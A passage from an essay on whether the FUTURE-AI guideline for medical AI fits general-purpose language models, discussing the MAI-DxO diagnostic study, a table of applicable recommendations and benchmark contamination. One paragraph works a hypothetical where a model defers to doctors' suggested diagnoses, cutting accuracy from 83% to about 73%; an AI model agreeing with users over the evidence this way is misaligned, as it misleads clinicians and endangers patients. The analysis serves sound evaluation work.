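The second objection to FUTURE-AI is therefore only partly right. The guideline could easily link its terms to the general definitions, and a company that sells to both hospitals and banks could then reuse some of its records. But a hospital never has to choose between a mammogram tool and a credit-scoring system, so it would gain little from a ranking that included both. It needs demanding pass marks for mammogram tools, which neither FUTURE-AI nor the general documents provide.

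### Models without a single intended use

General-purpose language models are harder to fit into a specialised framework. Under Usability 1, developers should define the tool's intended use at the start, but the same model can draft a discharge letter, suggest a diagnosis and plan a holiday.

Such models can be very good at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

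MAI-DxO has a narrower purpose than the models it is built on, so its developers could follow more of the guideline. This table considers some of the recommendations as they are written:

| | Could a system like MAI-DxO satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Usability 1: define the intended use | Yes, for the diagnostic system; not for the underlying model |
| Fairness 2: collect patients' attributes | For the test cases, but not for most of the text that trained the model |
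| Fairness 3: evaluate bias | Yes, for example by changing a patient's ethnicity in cases where it should not matter |
| Robustness 1: define sources of variation | Only partly, because users can type anything |
| Robustness 2: train on representative data | Hardly, if the team uses a model that someone else trained |
| Universality 3: evaluate on external data | Only with cases that the model did not see in training |
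| Universality 4: show local validity | Yes, on a hospital's own past cases |
| Traceability 4: audit and update | Yes, if the supplier announces every change to the model |
| Usability 5: evaluate clinical utility and safety | Not with simulated cases alone |

Universality 3 is especially hard to meet with published cases, because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark if checks showed that this was true of 40% or more of its cases. New or unpublished cases are a better test.

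The study is strong evidence of diagnostic ability, and the system's lead on typical cases makes that ability less likely to be limited to rare ones. But Usability 5 requires evidence from patient care, where a patient may forget a symptom and a wrong diagnosis may lead to a harmful treatment. Doctors may also ignore good advice, as they seem to have done in the trial of GPT-4.

Doctors can also make a system's advice less accurate by the way they ask for it. Suppose a system is right in 83% of cases when a doctor asks a neutral question, but when the doctor suggests a diagnosis first, it is right 95% of the time if the suggestion is correct and 60% of the time if it is wrong. If doctors' suggestions were correct in 36% of cases, the system's overall accuracy would fall to 0.36 × 95% + 0.64 × 60%, or about 73%. None of the 30 recommendations specifically covers this tendency to agree with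 the user. Developers could test for it under Robustness 3, but only if they thought of a doctor's opinion as a variation in the input.

A hospital can make the guideline easier to apply by approving a model for one task at a time and testing the whole product, including its instructions and its interface. But if it approves a chatbot for discharge letters, a doctor can still ask the same chatbot about a drug dose. The hospital would have to block such questions or check the logs for them.

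The general documents do not solve this problem either. Dhiman describes a widening gap between general-purpose AI and all three documents he compares. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them, according to European Parliament Research.
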